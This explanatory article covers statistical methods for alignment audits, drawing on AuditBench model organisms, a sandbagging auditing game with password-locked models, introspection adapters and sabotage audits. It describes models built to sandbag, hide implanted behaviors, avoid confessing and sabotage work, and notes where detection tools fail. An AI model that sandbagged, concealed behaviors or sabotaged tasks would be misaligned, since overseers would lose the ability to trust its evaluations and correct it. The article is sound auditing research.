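# Deciding whether a model has a hidden behavior when the audit evidence is weak

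## Audits that hint at a behavior without naming it

Alignment auditing is the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. AI companies audit their most capable language models before releasing them. Auditors may check whether a model flatters users, quietly favors one country's interests, or invents citations. Models pick up such behaviors in training, and developers do not always intend or notice them. A behavior may appear only in circumstances the auditor did not think to try. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, point out that a small change to a prompt can change the answer a great deal. Ruling out a behavior therefore means testing many variations of the same prompt, and even then audits miss things.

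Some audits produce a transcript that settles whether the model has the suspected behavior, but often the only evidence is that one tool reports the behavior more often on the model under audit (the target model) than on other models. Someone then has to decide, on evidence that would not convince a skeptic, whether to delay a release, investigate further or drop the matter.

Most audits start with conversation. The auditor writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), asks questions and follows up over several turns. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques that go beyond ordinary conversation but still use only the model's text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, the model generates the user's next message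 instead of the assistant's, which may bring out material that training has suppressed in the assistant's answers. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format.

Other tools need access to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations can carry information that never appears in the output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations, for example to separate honest statements from deceptive ones. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which a person can recognize and label. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations.

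An auditor can also test for a hidden behavior by training the target model. Kane and colleagues train between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, and find that models that already have the behavior in hidden form learn it faster. In trained self-report, the tool used in the case below, researchers instead train a model to describe its own learned behaviors.

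### Model organisms and AuditBench

All of these tools make mistakes, but researchers can't count the mistakes on an ordinary model because they don't know whether it has the behavior. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behavior, and test whether a tool can find it. They also run the same audit on control models, which they believe lack the behavior, to learn what the tool reports when there is nothing to find.

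An experiment by Kane and colleagues shows why the controls matter. They built five organisms, each with a different bad behavior, such as sycophancy or laziness, that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. They also built five controls without these behaviors. They tried ten prompting attacks on all ten models and took 100 completions per model for each attack. A judge language model then labeled each completion by whether it would persuade a neutral auditor that the behavior was present. The rates for organisms and controls were indistinguishable. Without the controls, an auditor could have mistaken the organisms' rates for evidence of a hidden behavior.

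AuditBench is a set of 56 model organisms for testing audit tools. It combines 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others have narrow triggers. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and another leans toward Russia's interests in policy discussions. The main models all start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available Meta model, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

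Sheshadri and colleagues implanted a behavior in one of two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. According to their blog post, the models trained on conversations then confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%, which was too often for good test cases. So the researchers collected the prompts that drew confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models again. One version of this training uses the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. A harsher version, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it lowered the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

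In AuditBench's standard test, an automated investigator (a language model with a set of audit tools) examines one of the 56 models and submits ten guesses at its hidden behavior. A judge model decides whether any guess is correct. Because every model in the set has a hidden behavior, the test measures how often an investigator finds the right one but cannot measure how often it would falsely flag a clean model. However, none of the 14 behaviors is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), so the models can serve as controls when an auditor suspects sandbagging.

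### The sandbagging exercise

Sandbagging worries evaluators because companies decide on safeguards partly by testing models for dangerous capabilities. If a model conceals such a capability, a company could release it with inadequate safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran to see whether auditors could catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models sandbagged, and on which tests.

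Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team made both from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless a particular string or format appears in the prompt. Without its password, Cedar imitated a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a wide range of tests. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model uses computer tools to find a hidden string. Oak's password was the indentation of its tool descriptions. It did badly with the usual four spaces and better with two. The passwords were used to establish which models were sandbaggers. To count as one, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test.

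Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign, though the red team had set them up to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives. Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was the weak Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, prompting and probes. It rated its suspicion of four models above 90% and would have deployed only Cedar. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so sharply that the team flagged it. The team also cleared Maple. It had no time to try the method on capture-the-flag challenges, so it missed Oak, and it still wrongly flagged Baobab and Yew.

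Every verdict of this kind falls into one of four cells. For the second phase they come out as follows.

| | Model sandbags | Model does not sandbag |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hit: 1 (Cedar) | False alarm: 2 (Baobab, Yew) |
| Not flagged | Miss: 1 (Oak) | Correct clearance: 1 (Maple) |

Sensitivity is how often the procedure flags a model that has the behavior, here 1 of 2, or 50%. The false alarm rate is how often it flags a model that doesn't have the behavior, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Prevalence is the share of audited models that have the behavior, here 2 of 5, or 40%. Prevalence is a property of the batch of models rather than the procedure, and in a real audit nobody knows it. A procedure is useful only if its sensitivity exceeds its false alarm rate, but the blue team's procedure flagged benign models at a higher rate than sandbagging ones. Five models are far too few to estimate any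 of these rates, and Taylor and colleagues decline to do so.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, describes the ten detection methods tried on these models as a "mixed success", though they are often said to have failed. The methods did not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones. Training on one correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time, but it sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so a gain did not prove sandbagging. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them.

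### A tool that makes models describe themselves

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new tool on Cedar and Oak. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe in plain English the behaviors it learned in training. It is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which researchers attach to a model without changing its original weights.

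To train one, the researchers start from a base model M, again Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in the main experiments. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of it, each with a behavior they have chosen: bringing up tidal pools in any context, say, or adding mistakes when a user asks for a spelling check. If Δᵢ stands for the change that gives copy i its behavior, the copy is M + Δᵢ, and the researchers know the correct description of it. They then train a single adapter A across all the copies to minimize the average of

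−log p(y | x), with the probability p taken from the model M + Δᵢ + A,

where x is a question about the model's unusual habits and y is the correct description for that copy. Only A changes in this step, and it is the same for every copy. To do well it has to draw on whatever differs between the copies, which is the Δᵢ.

The adapter has an easier way to lower that loss slightly: it can learn what sort of description is usually correct in the training set and give it regardless of the model it is describing. A final training stage discourages these invented reports. The researchers hold back 10% of the behaviors, collect the adapter's descriptions of the models with those behaviors, have a judge model grade each from 1 to 10, and train the adapter to favor the high-graded ones.

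Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter has a high false alarm rate. It tends to report behaviors from its training set in models that don't have them, most of all in the unmodified base model. In another of their tests, the target models had learned to comply with harmful requests in cipher. The first guess on one list drawn from the adapter's answers was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which the researchers call a common hallucination of the adapter.

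The audits of Cedar and Oak used an adapter whose training set included sandbagging models, each of which answered questions on a particular topic wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Most of the adapter's reports on Cedar and Oak described the same pattern, such as a model that gets current events questions wrong without a password. These reports resemble the behavior the red team built but do not describe it accurately. A smaller number described sandbagging without naming a topic, although the training set contained no such example.

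Because the answers did not match the truth, the researchers then used a more permissive score. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked whether each answer claimed any deliberate underperformance, suppressed capability or password-locked loss of performance, regardless of the details. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of answers for Cedar and Oak and 15.8% of answers for the AuditBench models, none of which was built to sandbag.

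Shenoy and colleagues describe the second figure, 15.8%, in two ways. In the paper, they report it as a false positive rate alongside a share of answers, and they explain in the appendix that they computed the same claim rate on the comparison models. In their blog post, they write instead that the adapter falsely attributes sandbagging to 15.8% of AuditBench models. A share of models would require applying a cutoff to each model, and it would not be comparable with 33.0% of answers. The figure is more likely a share of answers, because that fits the appendix and no whole number of models out of 56 comes to 15.8% (eight is 14.3%, nine is 16.1%).

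On that reading, 33.0% and 15.8% are percentages of answers, so they are not a sensitivity and a false alarm rate as in the table above, which counts models. Calculating those rates would require a rule, such as flagging any model with sandbagging claims in more than a quarter of its answers, and then a count of the models flagged and not flagged.

### Detection without identification

An auditor can detect that something is wrong with a model without identifying what it is. AuditBench rewards identification. The adapter's result on Cedar and Oak is detection at most, which makes it harder to check. If the adapter had reported that Oak does badly at capture-the-flag challenges when its tool descriptions have four-space indentation, an auditor could have changed the indentation and watched the score rise by about 13 percentage points. Instead, the adapter made vague claims of sandbagging more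 often than it did for other models. That result doesn't suggest such a specific test, so the only evidence is the comparison itself.

The 33.0% is high only by comparison with the AuditBench models, which share a base model with Cedar and Oak but each have some other implanted behavior and were trained not to confess to it. Shenoy and colleagues had no benign models built on the 70B Llama. Baobab, Maple and Yew were the obvious alternatives, but they come from other base models, and an adapter fits only the kind of model it was trained on. Cedar and Oak are also password-locked, like the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set. The researchers concede that the adapter may be responding to a shared trace of the training method or answer style rather than to sandbagging.

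It is also unclear how far the two models stand out from the controls. Their average is 17.2 percentage points higher, but control models differ from one another, and the text of neither account gives the spread of their rates or the number of questions in this test. A rate of 33% would be remarkable if all 56 controls were near 16%, but not if 42 were at 5% and 14 at 48%, which would give almost the same average. According to the caption of the paper's chart, the adapter predicts sandbagging more often for Cedar and Oak than for any non-sandbagging models. But that comparison is between groups of models, so it does not establish that every control stayed below 33%.

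Existing methods also produced some evidence, so Shenoy and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the adapter gives a detection signal where those methods found none. For Cedar, the probes and the single-demonstration training had both favored the correct conclusion. For Oak, the blue team had seen an 8-point gain from prompting on the capture-the-flag challenges, and training after the exercise produced a gain of about 35 points. An auditor with all of this evidence would be better placed than one with the adapter alone, provided the tools do not all fail on the same models.

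Finally, how much a result means depends on how many tries it was picked from. The adapter that performed best overall was trained on six categories of behavior, without the sandbagging models. The researchers used a seven-category adapter here because adding sandbagging had improved performance on the Institute's models. That is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it means that the 33.0% comes from an adapter chosen partly for how well it did on Cedar and Oak. An auditor in the field has a larger version of the same problem, because checking 50 models for 14 behaviors makes 700 comparisons, and some of them will look high by luck.

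## Turning tool outputs into a score

The 33.0% for Cedar and Oak is the share of answers that a judge model marked as claiming sandbagging. The judge sometimes mislabels answers, and a different set of questions would have given a different share. Calculating this share is one of several ways to turn transcripts into a score.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose that a fraction θ of a model's answers really do claim sandbagging. The judge marks most of these yes, but it also marks some of the other answers yes by mistake. For a judge, sensitivity is the share of real claims that it marks yes, and specificity is the share of other answers that it marks no. (Both describe single answers here, whereas the table in the previous section counted models.) The rate that the researchers observe is therefore

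observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

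If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the correction changes the sandbaggers' rate from 33.0% to (0.330 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 32.9%, and the controls' rate from 15.8% to 12.7%. If the specificity is 0.85 instead, the corrected rates are 24.0% and 1.1%. Depending on which specificity they assume, an auditor could report from the same yes marks that the sandbaggers claim sandbagging 2.6 times as often as the controls or 22 times as often. The difference between the rates changes much less, from 20 points to 23, because the false yes marks cancel when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other.

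Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the judge with a specificity of 0.95, that rate is 33.3%, so the correction hardly changed the 33.0%. Most hidden behaviors appear in far fewer answers than that, so raw rates will usually be too high.

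The correction recovers only how often the answers claim sandbagging. If the adapter invents a claim, even a perfect judge counts it.

The correction can also break down. If the specificity were below about 0.84, false yes marks alone would exceed the 15.8% observed on the controls, and the corrected rate would be negative. This happens in practice when auditors have too few labeled examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend items missing from a catalog, the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Low sensitivity can leave the reported rate far below the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents. By its rough calculation, a reported rate of 10% from such a judge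 could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. If the judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate.

The calculations above also assume that the judge errs equally often on the target's answers and the controls' answers. Unequal errors alone could explain the sandbagging result only if the judge marked about 25% of Cedar's and Oak's innocent answers yes, against 5% for the controls. That seems unlikely when the judge only has to recognize a claim of deliberate underperformance, but a judge's error rates do differ this much between models on harder tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models grade two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points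 behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, because the correction divides by a number that is small when the judge is poor, which magnifies the effect of any mismatch in error rates.

Transcript length may also affect the score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web-browsing AI agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If a target's transcripts are longer than the controls', its score could differ for that reason alone.

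The best protection is for a person to label a random sample of answers from each model. The auditor can then use prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled answers from its rate on all the answers. If the judge marks 33% of all answers yes, and in a sample of 100 it marks 35 yes where a person marks 31, the estimate is 33 − 4 = 29%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one. Lee and colleagues object that it goes wrong if the true rate in the labeled sample differs from the true rate in the answers under audit. This objection is a good reason not to reuse labels from another model, but it doesn't apply to a fresh random sample from the target. In a simulation of four agents by Ameur and colleagues, a correction that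 used the same error rates for every agent was off by as much as 24.5 points on average and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Random human checks kept the average error below 0.3 points.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared, and recommends correcting the judge's scores even when the judge agrees well with people. In one simulation, a judge whose agreement is conventionally called "almost perfect" still produced a false difference about 37% of the time, when the test's intended rate was 5%.

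Thirty labels are enough to reveal a badly biased judge, but they leave a wide margin of error. Under Lee and colleagues' interval formula, even 100 labeled claims and 100 labeled non-claims would leave the controls' 12.7% uncertain by about 5 points either way, no matter how many answers the judge marked. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, so at these rates their rule for dividing the labeling work gives nearly four non-claims for every claim.

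### Repeated answers count for less

A score also depends on which answers the auditor happened to collect. The textbook 95% interval for a rate is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), where n is the number of answers. It fails for small counts. If none of 20 answers shows the behavior, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certainly zero. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate toward one half before computing the margin, runs from 0% to 16% in this case. For a single yes/no rate from fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and advises against the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies. In his simulations, bootstrap intervals were usually too narrow.

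Both formulas treat every answer as independent evidence, but repeated answers to the same question are not independent. The introspection adapter's prompts include one about the model's most characteristic harmful tendency and another about the rules of thumb it relies on for a given task. The first might produce a sandbagging claim nearly every time and the second almost never, so repeating either prompt would add little evidence.

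Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between questions. It is 0 if repeated answers are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With m answers to each question, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

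*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) train a new model to imitate a suspect one, then ask the imitator 50 questions about itself and collect four answers to each, which is a typical design. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 200 answers are only as informative as 200 / 2.5 = 80 independent ones.

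If an auditor used this design on one target that scored 33.0% and one control that scored 15.8%, the gap would be 4.1 times its standard error with 200 independent answers per model, but 2.6 times with 80. The Wilson interval for the target would widen from 27–40% to 24–44%. With 80 answers, a gap that size would still be unusual between two models with the same true rate, but much less unusual than with 200.

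At this correlation, any number of answers to the same 50 questions can never provide more information than 100 independent answers, while asking 200 different questions once each would provide 200 independent answers. Asking the target and the controls the same questions and comparing them question by question also helps, because some questions draw more claims from every model and the comparison removes that shared variation.

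An auditor doesn't need to know the correlation in advance, and can average the answers to each question, then compute the standard error from the 50 averages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes this advice from Evan Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for evaluations. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites Miller's finding that properly computed standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

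Running the judge repeatedly on the same answer has the same weakness, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each judge the same items ten times. On the balanced half of their benchmark, the ratings of an item correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

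Questions can also form clusters, as when an auditor writes ten paraphrases of one prompt. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Treating each repository as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

An auditor can account for both judge error and clustering in a single interval, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a judge that compares reviews of scientific papers. The procedure draws a new set of papers at random from the original set, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the range that the calibration labels allow, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An auditor would redraw questions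 instead of papers. With only 50 questions, the interval may be too narrow, as Arawjo warns about the bootstrap.

### When the average hides the evidence

An accurate average can still be the wrong score to use. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five variants of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not trained them to hide it. The other two were benign. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of situations to try. It scored each transcript on several kinds of misbehavior, then produced average scores and a written report for each model.

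The averages and the report exposed only one saboteur, the one whose training examples came from a model told to do as much damage as possible. The other two were trained on examples of subtler sabotage, and their averages looked like those of the benign models. Sam Bowman, a researcher who did not know which model was which, then read the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly classified all five models within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish an error rate.

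The automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts, but lost that signal when it combined them. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that other misbehavior obscured the sabotage, since even the two benign variants behaved erratically. The result also depended on the comparison models, because the average scores would have distinguished all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5.

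For example, four models might each have 2,100 transcripts scored from 1 to 10. The first is an ordinary model, with 90% of its transcripts scoring 2 and 10% scoring 4. The second rarely sabotages. Its scores are the same as the first model's, except that 21 transcripts (1%) score 10 instead of 2, which raises its mean by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. The third is erratic but benign. It scores 4 in 14% of its transcripts and 2 in the rest, except for one that the judge wrongly scores 10. The fourth is slightly worse throughout, with 40% of its transcripts scoring 4 and 60% scoring 2.

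| Invented model | Mean | Share scoring 8 or more | 95th percentile | 99.5th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.20 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rare saboteur | 2.28 | 1% | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Erratic but benign | 2.28 | 0.05% | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Slightly worse throughout | 2.80 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The saboteur and the erratic model have the same mean. Collecting more transcripts would not separate them, because the means really are equal.

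The mean is the only column that picks out the model that is slightly worse throughout. It therefore suits behaviors that affect many answers slightly, such as mild flattery or sandbagging. Each question a sandbagging model fails looks like an honest mistake, and only the average over many questions reveals the sandbagging. Discussing their own audit, Treutlein and colleagues say they expect that reading individual transcripts would work much less well against subtle sandbagging, and that their automated agents do not yet investigate average performance effectively.

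The share of transcripts above a cutoff is a better score for behavior that is rare but blatant, though the judge's false positives can inflate it. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the saboteur's 21 severe transcripts and wrongly scores 1% of the others as severe. It will flag about 40 transcripts, roughly half of them false alarms, so the share will be nearly twice the true 1%. But a person can read 40 transcripts in an afternoon, which is roughly what Bowman did.

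High percentiles do a similar job without a fixed cutoff, but the share of transcripts above the percentile has to be smaller than the share that show the behavior. If a behavior occurs in 1% of transcripts, the 99.5th percentile catches it but the 95th misses it. Since nobody knows the rate beforehand, it is safer to compute several percentiles.

The maximum score across transcripts suits behavior so serious that one confirmed case is enough, such as a model disabling its own monitoring. It is a poor score for comparing models, because a single judge error can determine it and it tends to rise with the number of transcripts. If the judge wrongly gives a 10 to one transcript in a thousand, a harmless model has an 18% chance of getting at least one 10 in 200 transcripts and an 88% chance in 2,100. Auditors should compare maximums only between models with equal numbers of transcripts, and should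 read the transcript behind each one.

The same caution applies when the auditor picks the highest of several rates. Prasanna and colleagues score each imitator by its highest confession rate among versions saved during training, because some imitators confess freely at first and later learn to conceal. They scored their control, an imitator of a model with no hidden behavior, the same way. Its highest rate over 35 saved versions was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviors, but 16.5% for the other two. Before any training, the rates for those two had been 9% and 6.5%. Part of the rise may come from taking the highest of 35 measurements, and an auditor who measured the control only once would have set the baseline too low.

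None of these summaries can reveal a behavior that never appears in the transcripts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, an auditor needs 299 independent prompts for a better than 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Transcripts that share a seed instruction are not fully independent, so an auditor who reuses seeds needs more than 299.

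Scoring different situations separately can also help. Bowman found most of the sabotage in tasks where the model worked as a coding agent. If all of the invented saboteur's severe transcripts came from one twentieth of the situations, they would make up 20% of the transcripts in that group and raise its mean by 1.6 points, compared with 0.08 points across all transcripts.

With yes/no marks, as in the sandbagging case, the mean and the share above a cutoff are the same number. But the 33.0% is an average over two models, Cedar and Oak, whose rates could differ widely, so an auditor deciding what to do about Oak would need Oak's own rate. If the two models supplied equal numbers of answers, rates of 50% for Cedar and 16% for Oak would produce the same average, and the adapter would then have reported sandbagging no more often for Oak than for the controls. There is some reason to suspect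 a difference, because the red team had given Oak other odd behaviors as distractions, and Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often described those alongside the sandbagging or instead of it. They saw no such reports for Cedar.

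## Choosing the models to compare against

Suppose an auditor runs the introspection adapter on Oak alone, and 33 of Oak's 100 answers claim sandbagging. Whether 33% is high depends on what clean models score in the same audit. Statisticians call the spread of those scores the null distribution. The controls' average of 15.8% is its center, but the auditor also has to know how far from that average a clean model's score can be.

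### Clean models differ from one another

A clean model can score well above 15.8% for two reasons. The first is sampling error, since another 100 answers from the same model would give a somewhat different share. The second is that clean models differ in how often they claim sandbagging. One may do so in 8% of its answers and another in 25%, and collecting more answers would not remove that difference.

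Nobody has published how much the control models' rates vary, so the calculation uses assumed values. It covers one target model that gives 100 independent answers, and it treats the controls' average as exactly 15.8%.

If every clean model had the same true rate, their measured rates would differ only because of sampling error. The standard error would be √(0.158 × 0.842 / 100), or 3.65 percentage points, and 33% would lie 17.2 / 3.65 = 4.7 standard errors above the baseline. A clean model would score 33% or higher about once in 60,000 audits, by the exact binomial calculation.

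Suppose instead that the true rates of clean models have a standard deviation of 8 points. Independent variances add, so the scores of clean models have a standard deviation of √(3.65² + 8²), or 8.8 points, and a score of 33% is only 2.0 standard deviations above the average. If the scores are normally distributed, about one clean model in 40 would score at least that high.

| Answers from the target | Distance above baseline if clean models are identical | Distance if they vary by 8 points |
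|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 47.2 | 2.1 |

Collecting more answers from the same target reduces the sampling error in its measured rate, but doesn't show how unusual that rate is among clean models. After the first hundred or so answers, an auditor usually learns more by auditing another control model.

If Cedar and Oak were independent targets with 100 answers each and an average of 33.0%, the distance would rise from 2.0 to about 2.8. But the same red team made both in the same way, so anything in that process that makes the adapter claim sandbagging would affect both.

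The 8 points are invented, but an auditor can estimate the real figure from the controls by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of their scores and taking the square root. If the controls' scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points with 100 answers each, the remaining variance would be 77 − 13 = 64, which gives a standard deviation of 8 points. The estimate is imprecise when there are few controls. Assuming a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 8 points measured on five models is compatible with a true value from about 5 to 23. With 56 independent models, the range would be about 7 to 10.

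A normal curve is also the wrong shape here. Rates cannot fall below zero, and a few clean models may score far above the rest. The beta-binomial model allows for this by treating each audit as two random draws. First, the model's true rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Then the number of yes marks comes from a binomial distribution with that rate. The beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, with

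mean = α / (α + β) and variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1).

A mean of 15.8% and a standard deviation of 8 points give α = 3.1 and β = 16.7. With these parameters, a clean target would get 33 or more yes marks out of 100 about 5% of the time. That is twice the rate under a normal curve and nearly 3,000 times the rate if all clean models were identical.

The same two parameters improve the estimate of any one model's rate:

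estimated rate = (α + yes marks) / (α + β + answers).

This is partial pooling, in which each estimate combines a model's own answers with what is typical of the other models. A model with 10 yes marks out of 30 gets an estimate of 26%, while one with 330 out of 1,000 stays at 33%. Without pooling, the highest of 56 control scores would probably be too high, since the top model is likely to have got there partly by chance. The auditor should fit α and β to the controls alone, because including a target that sandbags would widen the estimated spread and make the target look more ordinary. Pooling the target's rate with the controls' is also a cautious choice, since it assumes that the target is one of them.

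### Ranking the target among the controls

The beta distribution is still an assumption. An auditor can avoid it by ranking the target among the controls and calculating

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of controls).

If the target is another clean model, it is equally likely to land in any place in the ranking, so with 56 controls it has a 1 in 57 chance of coming first. This holds only if the auditor uses the same questions, judge and number of answers for the target and the controls. Controls with fewer answers would have noisier scores and reach the extremes more often.

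With 56 controls, the p-value cannot go below 1/57, or 1.8%, even if the target claims sandbagging in every answer. If one control scores as high as the target, p is 3.5%, and if two do, it is 5.3%. This minimum matters more when an auditor tests many models or behaviors, since some will outscore every control by luck. A target one point above the highest control also gets the same p-value as a target 50 points above it, so the auditor should report the size of the gap too.

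The 56 AuditBench models count as fewer than 56 independent models because each behavior is shared by four of them, which leaves only 14 behaviors. If something about the flattery training leads the adapter to claim sandbagging, it probably does so for all four flattery models. If the scores of models with the same behavior have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, as it was for four answers to the same question, and the 56 models are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. If models with the same behavior always score alike, the 56 are equivalent to 14. A cautious auditor could keep one model per behavior, chosen before seeing any scores. The lowest possible p-value would then be 1/15, or 6.7%, so the result would miss the conventional 5% level even if the audited model ranked first. Even 14 may be too high, because all of the models share a base model and the same few training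 recipes.

This kind of duplication is easy to miss. Leong studied attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026). One experiment seemed to have 36 scenarios, which combined six kinds of task, two phrasings and three levels of similarity between the planted text and the task. But the code never used the similarity setting, so there were only 12 distinct texts, each appearing three times. Leong had counted successful attacks in 13 scenarios in one arm and 19 in the other. The corrected counts were 6 and 7, below the minimum of 10 that the study set in advance. After further data collection, one arm reached 10 and the other stopped at 9.

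When an event was never observed, Leong calculates an upper limit on its rate by counting distinct scenarios instead of trials. With n independent units and no events, the 95% limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). If no control in an audit scores as high as the target, the limit on the share of clean models that would score that high is 6.4% with 56 independent controls and 22% with 14.

### Estimating the far tail from a fitted curve

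To claim a p-value below the floor, an auditor has to extrapolate. Extreme-value theory offers a way, because the far tails of most common distributions have nearly the same mathematical form. The usual recipe is to choose a high cutoff u, keep only the scores above it, and fit

P(score > x) = P(score > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ how slowly it dies away.

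*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit to detect whether companies that sell access to language models secretly run a cheaper model or a less precise version of the advertised one. The audit scores each request by how often the probabilities behind the output differ noticeably from those of the advertised model. In tests on thousands of requests, no request run on the advertised model crossed the threshold, so the researchers could not measure the false positive rate directly. Instead, they used extreme-value theory to fit a curve to the tail of those requests' scores and estimated a rate below 1 in 100,000.

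The practical conclusion depends heavily on that curve. Guo and colleagues propose auditing about 3,000 requests a day and rejecting a company if more than three look dishonest. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an honest company would almost never fail. But a test with no errors on 3,000 requests would, by itself, be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000, at which an honest company would fail on about 35% of days.

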